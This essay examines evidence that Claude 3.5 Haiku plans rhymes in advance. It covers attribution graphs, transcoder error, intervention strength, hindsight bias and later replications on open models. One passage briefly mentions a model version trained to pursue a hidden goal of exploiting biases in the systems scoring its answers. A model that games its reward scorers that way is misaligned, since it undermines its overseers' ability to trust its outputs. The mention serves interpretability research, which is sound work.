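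Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had seen signs of planning in language models and in models that play games. Erik Jenner discussed a study of a chess-playing network in *38.3* (2024), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. Ideally, he and his co-authors would have found a clear search tree, a record of the network comparing possible sequences of moves. They settled for the broader finding that the network represents moves it is likely to make a little way into the future.

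A closer precedent is 2024 work by Pochinkov and colleagues, which *What's the plan?* (2026, a different paper from *Where's the Plan?*) cites as an earlier finding of implicit planning. They copied a model's internal state at the break between two paragraphs into another context and found that it carried information about the content of the next paragraph. Anyone who knew that result had a reason to look for planning at the line break in a poem.

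The computer scientist Cal Newport defended the opposite view in *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, arguing that language models cannot simulate the future. GPT-4 had failed at an arithmetic puzzle that required choosing which term of a sum to change, and at a poem whose first line depended on its last. Those failures are weak evidence about couplets, because planning a single line is easier than planning a whole poem. They also show only what GPT-4 wrote, and a model can represent a later word internally and still write a bad poem.

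The team's work on arithmetic may also have encouraged the guess. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path in the model estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. A rhyming word also has to meet two requirements, since it must make sense and rhyme. If the researchers already knew about the addition circuit when they turned to the poem, it was natural to look for a separate path for each.

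Improvisation was therefore a reasonable working guess, but the evidence did not justify near certainty. A well-informed researcher might have given planning a probability of a quarter or a third, but one in fifty would have been hard to justify. Someone who started at a quarter would have found the planned words interesting but not astonishing.

### Hindsight

The reader on LessWrong thought even the working guess was unreasonable. The reader argued that language models since at least GPT-2 had produced poetry that seemed impossible to write without anticipating a rhyme by "at least a handful of tokens". That evidence was available to everyone before 2025, and the argument has some force where rhymes are scarce. But the reader already knew the answer and was relying on an impression of what "feels possible". Nobody in the exchange counted how often models find a natural rhyme for an awkward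 ending like "grab it".

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He gave participants an account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how probable each of four outcomes had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Participants who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those who read that the British had won gave it about 57%. Other groups read that the war had ended differently, and they also gave the ending they read about a higher probability than participants who had read no ending.

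Memories of actual predictions shift in the same direction. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events, and later asked them to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

The essay *Hindsight Devalues Science*, on the website Read the Sequences, shows how strong hindsight bias can be. Daphna Baratz showed students supposed research findings, some true and some the opposite of the truth, and the students rated both kinds as what they would have predicted. One true finding was that people spend a larger share of their income in prosperous times than in a recession. Paul Lazarsfeld listed supposed findings about American soldiers in the Second World War that sound like common sense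 but are all the opposite of what the research found, such as that southerners coped better than northerners with the heat of the South Sea islands.

So we should discount the LessWrong reader's shock to some extent. We should also discount Batson's remark, since hindsight bias distorts people's judgements of what they would have guessed before seeing a result. The person who replied on LessWrong recognises this problem, writing that interpretability researchers are often surprised by the specific mechanism a model uses, even though it seems obvious in hindsight.

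The researchers' recollection that they expected improvisation is more credible, because hindsight bias would have led them to overstate how much they had expected planning. The bias is more likely to have affected the milder accounts, in which they said they had thought all along that models plan in general.

Documents from before the study are a better guide to what was obvious than anyone's recollection. *Anticipation in LLMs* suggested that models might well need to think ahead, while Newport thought they could not. Informed people disagreed, so neither answer was obvious.

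### HARKing and its reverse

In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", for presenting a hypothesis formed from the results as though it had come first. Evans and colleagues also criticise this habit. If Lindsey and colleagues had done this, they would have written that they predicted planned words at the newline position and found them there.

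The researchers reported the guess that failed and said they got the idea of planning from the graph. One of Kerr's complaints about HARKing (presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first) was that it hides from other researchers which ideas did not work. Reporting the failed guess avoids that.

People can remember a guess as more definite than it was. A team that had barely thought about how a model rhymes might see planned words, feel surprised, and conclude that it must have expected the opposite. It might then describe a vague assumption as a hypothesis, and later as a goal. The wording of the accounts, which ranges from "initially hypothesized" to "set out to show", is consistent with this but doesn't prove it happened. The researchers described the circuit they expected in some detail, which suggests that they had a definite idea beforehand, although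 they could also have worked out afterwards what an improvising model would look like inside.

A guess that became more definite in this way would do less harm than HARKing. It would make the researchers seem more surprised than they were, but it wouldn't lead anyone to mistake the graph for a test of a prediction about planning. It would matter mainly to readers who take the surprise as a sign that the researchers checked their result especially carefully.

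The writer of the LessWrong reply gives an example of surprise having that effect. While working on *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team found features that responded to the word "the" in particular contexts. They took these for a sign of a bug in their setup and investigated for a while before they understood why such features would be useful to the model. In their account of the poem, Lindsey and colleagues report that the graph suggested planning and that they then tested the idea with interventions. They don't describe a similar period of suspicion.

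## The attribution graph as an exploratory observation

Lindsey and colleagues write that they began the poetry analysis looking for evidence of improvisation and did not think of planning features until they saw them. They got the planning hypothesis from the graph of the carrot couplet, so that graph can't independently test it, though it could still count as evidence against improvisation.

### What each hypothesis predicts for "rabbit"

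The researchers traced the graph backwards from "rabbit", which the model chooses after it has written "His hunger was like a starving".

If the model improvises, features for the sound of "grab it" and features for hungry animals combine only at this last position. Both sets of features support "rabbit", so it becomes more likely than "habit", which only rhymes, or "horse", which only fits the meaning.

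Features for specific end words are already active at the newline if the model plans its rhymes, but not if it improvises. Features for the rhyme sound would not distinguish the two hypotheses, because even an improvising model has to represent the sound of the first line somewhere.

### The path to "rabbit"

The path that Lindsey and colleagues found starts at the token "it", at the end of the first line. Features there activate a group of features that the researchers labelled as rhyming with "eet", "it" or "et". This group activates features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline position. These have positive edges to features at the last position that promote saying "rabbit", which promote the word itself. The fuller graph also contains features for words with an "ab" sound, as in "grab".

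"Habit" is the more informative candidate. A "rabbit" feature might be active simply because the first line mentions a carrot, but "habit" has nothing to do with carrots and rhymes with "grab it". The researchers also report that the planned-word features were active only at the newline position. A feature that responded to carrots would probably have been active earlier, around the word "carrot".

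The role of meaning is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues say that the model uses both the poem's meaning and its rhyme to find candidate words, but the path they describe goes through features for sound. It explains the candidates' rhyme better than it explains why one of them, "rabbit", is related to the carrot in the poem.

The researchers also traced a second graph from "like" in the middle of the line. In it, the same "rabbit" features at the newline position promote features for a comparison that ends in a noun, and those promote "like".

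The second graph is closer to a test than the first. The researchers already had the idea of planning when they made it, and they wanted to know whether the planned word affected the middle of the line. They might have found no path from "rabbit" to "like", which would have suggested that the model merely stored the word. But they used the same tool and tested only one word, from the couplet that had given them the idea.

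### What the graphs refute and what they suggest

If the two graphs are accurate, improvisation can't fully explain this couplet. The first graph contradicts the claim that the model considers particular rhyming words only at the last position, and the second contradicts the claim that it writes the line without regard to the ending.

Improvisation could still have contributed. Lindsey and colleagues find several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they study, and a last-minute search for a rhyme could run alongside a plan. They call the components at the newline position important, but they don't say how much of the support for "rabbit" passed through them. They do give such a figure for some prompts in several languages, where between 10% and 58% of the paths ran through the features they highlighted. Without a similar figure for the couplet, the graph fits both a model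 that relied mainly on its plan and one that would have reached "rabbit" at the last position anyway.

The features at the newline position could also have a more ordinary explanation than planning. The researchers often found information stored on line breaks and punctuation. For example, features for harmful requests were often active on the line break after a user's message. A line break may therefore hold a summary of the text before it, and "rabbit" and "habit" could be part of a record of how the first line sounded. The edges from "rabbit" to later words suggest that later steps use this information, but the model might have recorded it for some other purpose, as in the "breadcrumbs" account of looking ahead. The graph makes planning a good hypothesis but doesn't rule out this alternative.

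### Approximation, pruning and grouping

All of this describes the replacement model. As the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder fails to capture, so the replacement model's exact match with Claude 3.5 Haiku's output on the couplet is no evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% for the largest Haiku transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes contribute significantly even to the graphs they chose to highlight.

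Pruning removes more, using thresholds that Ameisen and colleagues chose by hand and call arbitrary. In their example, a prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while a laxer one left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87. The score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from the remaining features. For the graphs in the study of Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues also tagged nodes of interest so that pruning would not remove them. Pruning only deletes things, so it can't have created the planned words, but it could have made them look more central by deleting other features that were active at the same position.

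Labelling and grouping leave more room for error, because they depend on judgement. Ameisen and colleagues say they group features partly according to the claim they are making about the mechanism. They also often mislabelled features when they had only example texts to go on. In their work on arithmetic, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They discovered such mistakes by checking features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

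We can't check the poem as thoroughly, because nobody can list every context in which "rabbit" might matter. But features tied to specific words are among the easiest to label, and "rabbit" is a much safer label than something like "comparison phrase ending in a noun". The first graph is therefore better supported than the second.

### About half of the poems

Lindsey and colleagues examined other poems besides the carrot couplet. In a footnote, they say they found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated. For the rest, they suggest that the transcoder may lack features for the planned words, or that the model may not always plan.

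These explanations have very different consequences. Let $p$ be the share of poems in which the model plans, $s$ the probability that the tool reveals planned words when they are there, and $f$ the probability that it reports them when they are not. Then

$$p\,s + (1-p)\,f \approx 0.5$$

With no false alarms ($f = 0$), the model plans in half of the poems if the tool detects every planned word, and in all of them if the tool detects only half of the planned words. With false alarms, the share could be below half. For example, if the tool detects every planned word but also reports a planned word in a quarter of the poems without planning, the model plans in only a third of the poems.

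The guess that Claude 3.5 Haiku improvises its rhymes may have been wrong about the carrot couplet but right about many other poems. Lindsey and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they say their results concern specific examples.

Lindsey and colleagues observe that planned words seem to be represented by ordinary features for those words, not by special planning features. A researcher could therefore take a poem without apparent planned words and check whether the transcoder has a feature for the word that ended the line. If a line ends in "night", and a "night" feature is active when the model reads that word elsewhere but not at the line break before the line, then a gap in the transcoder becomes a less likely explanation for the absence of apparent planned words. Lindsey and colleagues don't report doing this.

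The check would need care, because the model can represent one word with many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. So one inactive "night" feature would not show that the model had no representation of "night".

### Why the tool could hardly have shown an absence of planning

The detection rate $s$ also determines how strongly a carrot graph with no planned words would have supported the conclusion that the model did not plan that line. Such a graph would have been good evidence if the tool rarely misses planned words, but weak evidence if it misses half of them, as in the invented example where the probability of planning fell only from 0.2 to 0.12. The footnote is consistent with either rate, so the researchers had no basis for treating such a graph as strong support for improvisation.

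Improvisation predicts a pattern of its own, in which sound and meaning combine at the last position. A graph can show that pattern, but this would only establish that the model had a last-minute route to "rabbit". To conclude that it had no other route, the researchers would have to rule out planned words hidden in the error nodes, or represented in a way the transcoder had not learned.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method fails on questions about why a model does *not* do something, because attribution graphs leave out inactive features. A partial remedy is to compare two similar prompts and look for features that are active on only one. Ameisen and colleagues describe using this approach to study how the model recognises names, comparing the basketball player Michael Jordan with an invented "Michael Batkin". A researcher could similarly compare a couplet that has planned words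 with one that seems to have none. That might explain why a known feature was inactive, but it would not reveal a feature that the transcoder never learned.

Lindsey and colleagues consider using the method to audit a model for dangerous behaviour. They write that failing to find a problem would justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed the problem. By the same reasoning, failing to find planning would be only weak evidence that the model does not plan.

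If the team really set out to show that the model doesn't plan, they chose a tool, the attribution graph, that could hardly do it. With one couplet, they could realistically either make a striking discovery of planning or learn very little.

This asymmetry doesn't weaken the positive finding, because a tool can miss half of all planned words without ever showing one that isn't there.

### What the surprise says about the tool

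The couplet is some evidence that researchers can find something in an attribution graph that they did not expect. A sceptic might doubt this because people label the features, group them and decide which paths to draw. The researchers were looking for features that met at the last position, and the graph contained features there that promoted "rabbit" and words ending in "t". They could have used those features to explain the rhyme as improvisation and treated the activity at the line break as a curiosity, but they reported planning, a mechanism they had not been looking for.

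The couplet was one of several results that surprised Lindsey and colleagues. They also studied a version of the model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in the systems used to score its answers. They assumed that this version would represent those biases only where they were relevant, but a feature for the biases was active in all 100 of the short conversations they tried. The structure of the addition circuits surprised them too. These surprises are evidence that the method does more than confirm its users' expectations.

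However, Lindsey and colleagues wanted a tool that could surprise them, and they compare theirs to a microscope. People who hope to find unexpected mechanisms may scrutinize one less strictly than the argument from confirmation bias assumes. The researchers also report that a trained reader can identify the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes. That speed is convenient for exploration, but someone reading a large graph quickly can also see a pattern that isn't there.

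The surprise is evidence that the researchers' expectations didn't produce the finding, but it doesn't rule out other sources of error, since a faulty instrument can also surprise its users. The content of the finding is better evidence against random error. Of the transcoder's 30 million features, those the researchers found at the line break included two for words that rhyme with "grab it", and the model went on to write one of those words. Tracing backwards from "rabbit" makes researchers more likely to find a "rabbit" feature if one is active, but it doesn't cause one to be active at the line break.

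### What the failed guess costs

The guess that the model improvises its rhymes did not come from a theory. Lindsey and colleagues give only the informal reason that language models learn to predict one word at a time, which does not imply that they improvise. If Eddington's photographs had shown no shift in the stars, physicists would have had to revise or give up general relativity. No theory had to be revised when the model turned out to represent "rabbit" already at the line break, but the finding did show that the training method is a poor basis for inferring that a model doesn't plan.

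Because the guess was loose, the researchers were right to take the graph seriously when the two conflicted. If a well-supported theory had ruled out planning, they would have had good reason to suspect the tool before giving up the theory. But a conflict with a loose guess is also weak evidence about whether the tool is accurate. To test its accuracy, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer.

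### Mechanistic unfaithfulness

The main worry about accuracy is that the replacement model may produce the right outputs through the wrong mechanism, which the researchers call mechanistic unfaithfulness. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting a list, which many algorithms can do with the same result. The transcoder is not guaranteed to have learned the same algorithm as the original model.

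In one example from the Haiku study, a graph suggested that activating a feature for unknown names would make the model decline to answer. When Lindsey and colleagues activated it in the original model, the model did not decline. They say such failures were uncommon in their case studies. Ameisen and colleagues measured the problem more generally by making the same change in the original model and the repaired replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The differences grew considerably over later layers. The evidence for the long path from the line break to the last word is therefore less secure than the evidence for any single step in it.

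Artefacts could distort the evidence in either direction. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* finds that, in a toy model with a known circuit, the transcoder could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step connections. If that happened with a poem, a real chain from the rhyme to a planned word to "say rabbit" might appear as a direct link from the rhyme to "say rabbit". The graph would then look like improvisation even though the model had planned. This artefact would not create false evidence of planning, but it is another reason to distrust a graph without planned words.

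An artefact could not have created the appearance of planning by carrying "rabbit" back from the end of the line, because a feature at the line break can draw only on that position and earlier ones. The transcoder also reads the original model's actual state at the line break, so before the original model wrote "His", it must have held whatever information made the "rabbit" feature active.

But that information might not have included the word "rabbit". The original model might have held the sound of "grab it" and the topic of carrots separately and combined them only at the last position, while the transcoder combined them at the line break. Training limits this, because a feature that added "rabbit" where the original model did not would make the reconstruction worse. It is still possible, though, because the reconstruction error is about a fifth. In that case, the researchers' initial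 guess would have been right, and the graph would have surprised them just as much.

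## The interventions as tests of the planning hypothesis

If the "rabbit" and "habit" features at the newline position represent planned words, changing them should change how the second line ends and the words leading up to that ending. If they are a by-product of reading the first line, or an artefact of the transcoder, the model should write much the same line without them. The graph that suggested planning to Lindsey and colleagues couldn't show what Claude 3.5 Haiku would write after they altered its internal state. The intervention results therefore played no part in forming the hypothesis and could have counted against it.

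### Effects that the method guarantees

To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal activity. To inject one, they set it to a high positive value. Because a feature contributes to many layers, they also have to choose a range of layers in which to make the change. Ameisen and colleagues call their procedure constrained patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record how active each feature is.
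2. Change the chosen features, and calculate what the MLP layers in the range would put out with that change and no other.
3. Hold those layers at the calculated outputs, and let the model compute everything after the range for itself.

Holding the outputs fixed prevents double counting. If the researchers just added a feature's contribution at every layer, the change at layer 2 might already have altered layer 3 before they changed layer 3 directly.

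The drawback is that some predictions can't fail. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C making a certain word more likely. When the researchers suppress A, they get the fall in B "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it, because the calculation uses the same fixed connections that produced the graph. Only the effects on C and on the word test the graph.

The couplet contains a likely example. In its graph, features for the "it" sound excite "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the sound features, activity in the "rabbit" and "habit" features fell below a tenth of its normal level. The method may have made this drop inevitable, even though it looks like a successful prediction. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that some of their validation is trivial for this reason, which is partly why they give most weight to what the model writes.

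### The last word

The researchers made the same kinds of interventions in two settings. In one, they supplied the second line as far as "His hunger was like a starving" and measured the probability of each ending. In the other, the model wrote the whole second line, and they used 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each final word occurred. The table gives some of the most common endings.

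| Change at the newline position | Ending after "His hunger was like a starving" | Last word when the model writes the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3% | it 30%; gift, bit and hit 1% each |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
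| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4%, bar 3% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme and inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5% |

If the model plans its rhymes, it should be less likely to end the line with "rabbit" when the researchers suppress that word at the line break. The probability would barely change if the model were improvising, because it would not yet be using a particular rhyme word at that point. Suppressing the word lowered the probability from 81% to 2%.

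The rise of "habit" from 19% to 95% is less informative than it looks, because "rabbit" and "habit" had nearly all the probability between them, and anything that removed "rabbit" would have left most of it to "habit". The rise does show that the suppression was selective, since "habit" remained likely even though it shares most of its sound with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed both words, the model had no clear favourite, though "crab, it" still rhymes with "grab it".

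The experiments on rhyme sounds are weaker tests. When the researchers suppressed the "it" rhyme, the model chose animals that made sense but didn't rhyme, such as "jaguar". When they put an "ee" rhyme in its place, the model chose "chimpanzee". But an improvising model could also store the sound of the first line at the line break. If the researchers changed that sound, then on reaching the last word the model would look for a starving animal that fit the new rhyme, and might well choose "chimpanzee".

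The fall in "rabbit" is the result in this setting that an improvising model would be least likely to produce. But the fall doesn't distinguish planning from storage, because a model that only stored "rabbit" would lose the word just as completely.

### Steering at each position

Lindsey and colleagues repeated one intervention at each token of the prompt in turn to check whether a strong enough push towards a word would produce that word wherever they applied it. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", injected a "green" feature taken from a different poem, and measured the probability that the line would end in "green". Only the intervention at the newline position had an effect.

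This prediction could have failed in two ways. "Green" might have become more likely wherever the researchers injected it, which would mean the features could make the model produce a word from any position. Or the effect might have appeared at a different position, such as the last one, where an improvising model selects the rhyme word. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports the second result in two small open models. The intervention worked at the last token of the prompt and had no effect at the newline.

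The "green" feature is an ordinary feature that is active when the model reads the word "green", even misspelled. Injecting it in the middle of a line should therefore have much the same effect as the model having just read "green" there, which would give it no reason to end the line with that word. Injecting the same feature at the line break leads the model to write "green" several tokens later. Planning explains why the position matters, but the idea that injection simply pushes the model toward writing "green" does not.

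However, Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed during interventions, at their values from the unaltered run. If the researchers did the same here, the last position drew on each earlier token as much as before, so a word injected at a token it hardly drew on had little chance of affecting the output. The experiment would then show that the model's final step takes its information about the ending from the line break, but not whether that information is normally a chosen word or just a sound.

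### The middle of the line

The graph traced from "like" had suggested that the planned word also shapes the words leading up to it. To test this, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the newline position and let the model continue from "His hunger was". The model then wrote "a powerful habit" instead of its original continuation, "like a starving rabbit".

Of all the experiments on the couplet, this one best separates planning from storage. A model that only stored its rhyme word would have written "like a starving" as before and then needed another ending. When the researchers supplied "like a starving" themselves, the model ended the line with "habit", which makes little sense there, but when it wrote the middle of the line itself, it used words that suit "habit".

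Lindsey and colleagues also report it in little detail, giving one continuation for each condition and no probabilities. The model ends this line with "habit" about a third of the time without any intervention, so "a powerful habit" may already have been a close second choice. If so, almost any disturbance might have produced it. To rule this out, we would need to know how much the middle of the line varies from sample to sample, or how it responds to an equally strong change in some unrelated feature. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compares steering with ordinary sampling in other models, and finds that steering changes the middle of the line more than sampling does in the larger models but not in the smallest.

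Another objection is that the "rabbit" features might affect the subject of the line rather than its ending. If suppressing them turned the model away from animals, nothing would prompt it to compare hunger to a starving animal. It might write about something else and improvise "habit" at the end.

The whole-line samples give some evidence against the view that the suppression removed the subject. With "rabbit" suppressed, one of the lines the model wrote was "The rabbit knew he really craved it". The animal was still in the poem, but not at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues don't say how many lines were like this.

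### The whole line

The model has the most freedom to prepare for an ending when it writes the entire second line. If it plans ahead, an injected word should come at the end of lines that lead up to it naturally. If the injection affected only the last word, the model would write its usual lines about a hungry animal, and "green" would either not appear or appear where it made no sense.

In the whole-line experiment, the model ended 73% of its lines with "green", including "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". When the researchers supplied the line as far as "starving", "green" had a probability of only 17%, or 41% if we add "gremlin green" and "rat's green". The researchers also injected "green" less strongly in the whole-line experiment, at 5 times the reference maximum instead of 15. The weaker injection produced "green" more often when the model could choose the words leading up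 to the ending, as we would expect if it writes towards the injected word.

However, some of the effect seems to come from a change of subject. Green also appeared in lines that ended in other words, such as "delighted by its orange-green sheen" and "debating whether it was green or red". The injection evidently made green a topic of the line as well as its likely ending, so planning may not account for the full 73%.

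Suppressing "rabbit" cut its share of endings from 22% to 2%, as predicted. But "habit" also fell, from 34% to 26%. With 500 independent samples in each condition, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times. If the other endings had absorbed the probability "rabbit" lost in proportion to their previous shares, "habit" would have risen to about 43%. The ending "it" rose to 44%, very close to its proportional share.

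This result counts against a simple picture where the model holds two candidates and falls back on the second if it loses the first. Planning doesn't require a fallback, so the result doesn't refute the hypothesis, but "a powerful habit" looks less typical than it did as a single example. The "habit" features kept 98% of their normal activity, so the suppression didn't switch them off directly. It may have interfered with "habit" at a later step, perhaps because the two words sound alike. Endings other than "habit", "it" and "rabbit" rose from about 10% of the total to 28%, which suggests the suppression also made the model's choice of ending less focused. Lindsey and colleagues don't discuss the fall in "habit" endings.

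The many lines ending in "it" raise a different problem. At baseline, a third of the lines ended this way, as in "he was gonna stab it". With both "rabbit" and "habit" suppressed, 30% still did, and some of them rhymed well, such as "debating if it was right to snag it". So the model can rhyme this couplet without either planned word the researchers found. It may have planned these endings in a way the transcoder didn't capture, or improvised them.

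### Twenty-five other poems

Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and report that the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If the carrot couplet were a fluke, the injections would seldom have worked in other poems.

Seventy per cent of 25 is not a whole number, so the cases are probably 50 poem-word pairs, with 35 successes. If so, and if the pairs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 56% to 81%.

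Lindsey and colleagues do not report how often the lines ended in "rabbit" or "green" without an injection. This control rate was presumably close to zero, so the omission matters little. The four original lines that they print end in "night", "us all", "might" and "flawed", and few first lines end in a word that rhymes with "rabbit" or "green". It would be more useful to know what happened when the researchers injected the same features at other positions in these poems, or how often the model used "rabbit" or "green" in the middle of the line instead of at the end.

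The scoring is harder to defend. Lindsey and colleagues list "Soft and slow like a timid hare" among the successes for "rabbit", though it doesn't end in that word. Either they counted words of similar meaning, contrary to their own description, or they put a failure in the wrong list. The line is one of only eight examples. If one in eight of the 35 successes had the same problem, the success rate under strict scoring would be about 61%, still far above any plausible control rate. The line also suggests that the "rabbit" feature can lead the model to the idea of the animal without determining which word it uses.

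A high success rate still wouldn't show that the model normally plans. The injections show that the model *can* build a line around a word the researchers put at the line break, but the model may or may not plan this way without the intervention.

If only about half of these 25 poems had planned-word features, as in the poems that Lindsey and colleagues investigated, that half could account for at most about 50 percentage points of the 70% success rate. The injection must then also have worked in some poems where the tool showed no planned words. In those poems, the model might have planned words that the transcoder missed, or the injection might have created a plan where there would have been none.

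Suppression is better evidence than injection of what the model does unaided, because it interferes with features that are already active. In the carrot couplet, the features were active before anyone intervened, suppressing them changed the line, and injecting another word steered the line toward that word. For the 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues report only injections.

### The strength of the push

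In most of the couplet experiments, the researchers suppressed features to minus 10 times their normal activity, and in one to minus 15. For the Dallas example, they used minus 2. A transcoder feature is never negative on its own, so these settings remove any planned word and also push the model's internal state hard in the opposite direction. A model that chose its rhyme at the last position might also avoid "rabbit" if the line break carried such a strong signal against it.

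Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of intervention strengths "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". They say they often have to use negative multiples, because setting features to zero doesn't change the output enough, and that they often inject features well above their typical activity. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. They also observe that many features often share one role, in which case the role would still be filled after a few of them were suppressed.

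That explanation is plausible, but if "rabbit" stayed likely after the researchers set its features to zero, it might also be because the model could reach the word by improvising at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues don't report the result of setting the features to zero in the couplet. The fall from 81% to 2% therefore shows that a change at the line break can block "rabbit", but not how much the model ordinarily depends on the plan.

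The strong suppression may have had side effects. At baseline, the printed sample lines begin with a capital letter and have varied openings. With "rabbit" and "habit" both suppressed, all six printed lines begin with a lower-case "de", in words like "delighted", "debating" and "delicious", a pattern the planning hypothesis does not predict.

Still, mere damage to the model would be unlikely to explain why the injection worked only at the newline position, or why lines ending in "green" so often led up to the word sensibly. Gentler steering has also worked in other models. *What’s the plan?* steered models by 1.5 times the average difference between their states after lines with two different rhymes, and this was usually enough to change the rhyme. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but that change is much closer to a difference that arises naturally.

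### Choices made before and after the results

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't relabel a feature to fit the outcome. They also say they tried to run validation experiments only after picking their case studies, so that success would not decide which cases they presented.

The researchers also had more freedom in how they intervened. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically try an intervention at a range of layers and use the one that gives the largest effect. Each extra layer or intervention strength they try gives the prediction another chance to come true.

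How much this weakens a result depends on what the researchers selected for. Choosing the layer where suppression works best will exaggerate how far the probability of "rabbit" falls. That choice is much less likely to produce a coherent new line by accident, because a search for the largest fall in "rabbit" doesn't favour lines that lead up to "habit". The size of the effects is therefore less trustworthy than the evidence from what the model wrote.

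A cleaner test would have chosen the layer and strength using the carrot couplet, applied them unchanged to new poems, and scored the results by a rule set in advance. The experiment on 25 poems comes closest, but Lindsey and colleagues don't say how they chose its settings, and the "hare" line casts doubt on the scoring.

The other limit is the small number of cases. A project page on the funding site Manifund, for the research that became *What's the plan?*, says Anthropic gave only a single piece of evidence for a single prompt. This criticism overlooks the 25 poems, but it is nearly right about suppression and the middle of the line, where the reported tests all use the carrot couplet. These tests bear most directly on whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans when nobody interferes.

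## Later studies that began from the planning hypothesis

Lindsey and colleagues got the idea of planning from their own graph, but readers of their paper could start with the idea and look for planning in other models. Their account of Claude 3.5 Haiku makes several predictions about those models, each of which could prove false. A model should represent the rhyme before the second line begins, hold it at the newline position, use it to end the line, and choose the earlier words to fit it.

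Three papers from 2026 tested these predictions on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Their conclusions appear to conflict, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. In *What's the plan?*, Jim Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" and report it in models with as few as one billion parameters. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen report that even the larger models they studied seldom plan far ahead in couplets. In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui report that only one of 14 models relies on a rhyme held at the newline.

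### Changing the rhyme from the first line

Maar and his co-author Denis Paperno wrote on their Manifund page that they aimed to show that language models plan implicitly in poetry. They were therefore hoping for the result that had surprised Anthropic's researchers, and had less reason to be suspicious when they found it.

Maar and colleagues studied 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Most came in two versions, a base version and one trained further to follow instructions. For each of ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "night", they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines. They averaged a model's internal state at the end of the lines in each family, and used the difference between two families $A$ and $B$ as a steering vector:

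$$s_{A \to B} = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A)$$

They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline, and let the model write the second line. If the model uses a representation of the rhyme at that token, the second line should end with a rhyme from family $B$, even though the first line still ends with a word from family $A$. In most models, steering produced a family $B$ rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced a correct rhyme. The exceptions were the models that rhymed worst without steering.

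However, the last word of the first line was the only place where steering worked in every model, typically in the lower layers. A model that improvises could pass this test by choosing a rhyme for the altered word only when it reaches the end of its own line.

An experiment by Ma and Rui shows the same problem more clearly. They ran a model on a first line ending in "dark" and replaced its internal state at that word with the state from a run where the line ended in "night". The second line then ended in "light". They replaced the state at the lowest layer, which is nearly the same as editing the word in the prompt. Ma and Rui describe such a result as conditioning on the rhyme word in the first line, not as planning. Maar and colleagues count success at the same position as evidence that the model has planned its rhyme, and this difference in criteria accounts for much of the difference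 between "universal" and "one of 14".

The scores that Maar and colleagues report also rise with model size and instruction tuning. The trend is hard to interpret because the ability to rhyme rises too, and there is little rhyming to steer in a model that rarely rhymes. Jacopin adds that the steering vectors vary greatly in length, from about 4 in one small Llama model to 116 in a small Gemma model, so multiplying each by 1.5 may steer some models much more strongly than others.

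### The newline position

Steering at the newline is a better test, because a model that only attends back to the last word of the first line would be unaffected by the change. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there in only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B (9B means 9 billion parameters). Ma and Rui found it only in Gemma 3 27B, though they didn't test any Gemma 2 models. The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the state at one position in every layer.

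| Model | State replaced at the last word | State replaced at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
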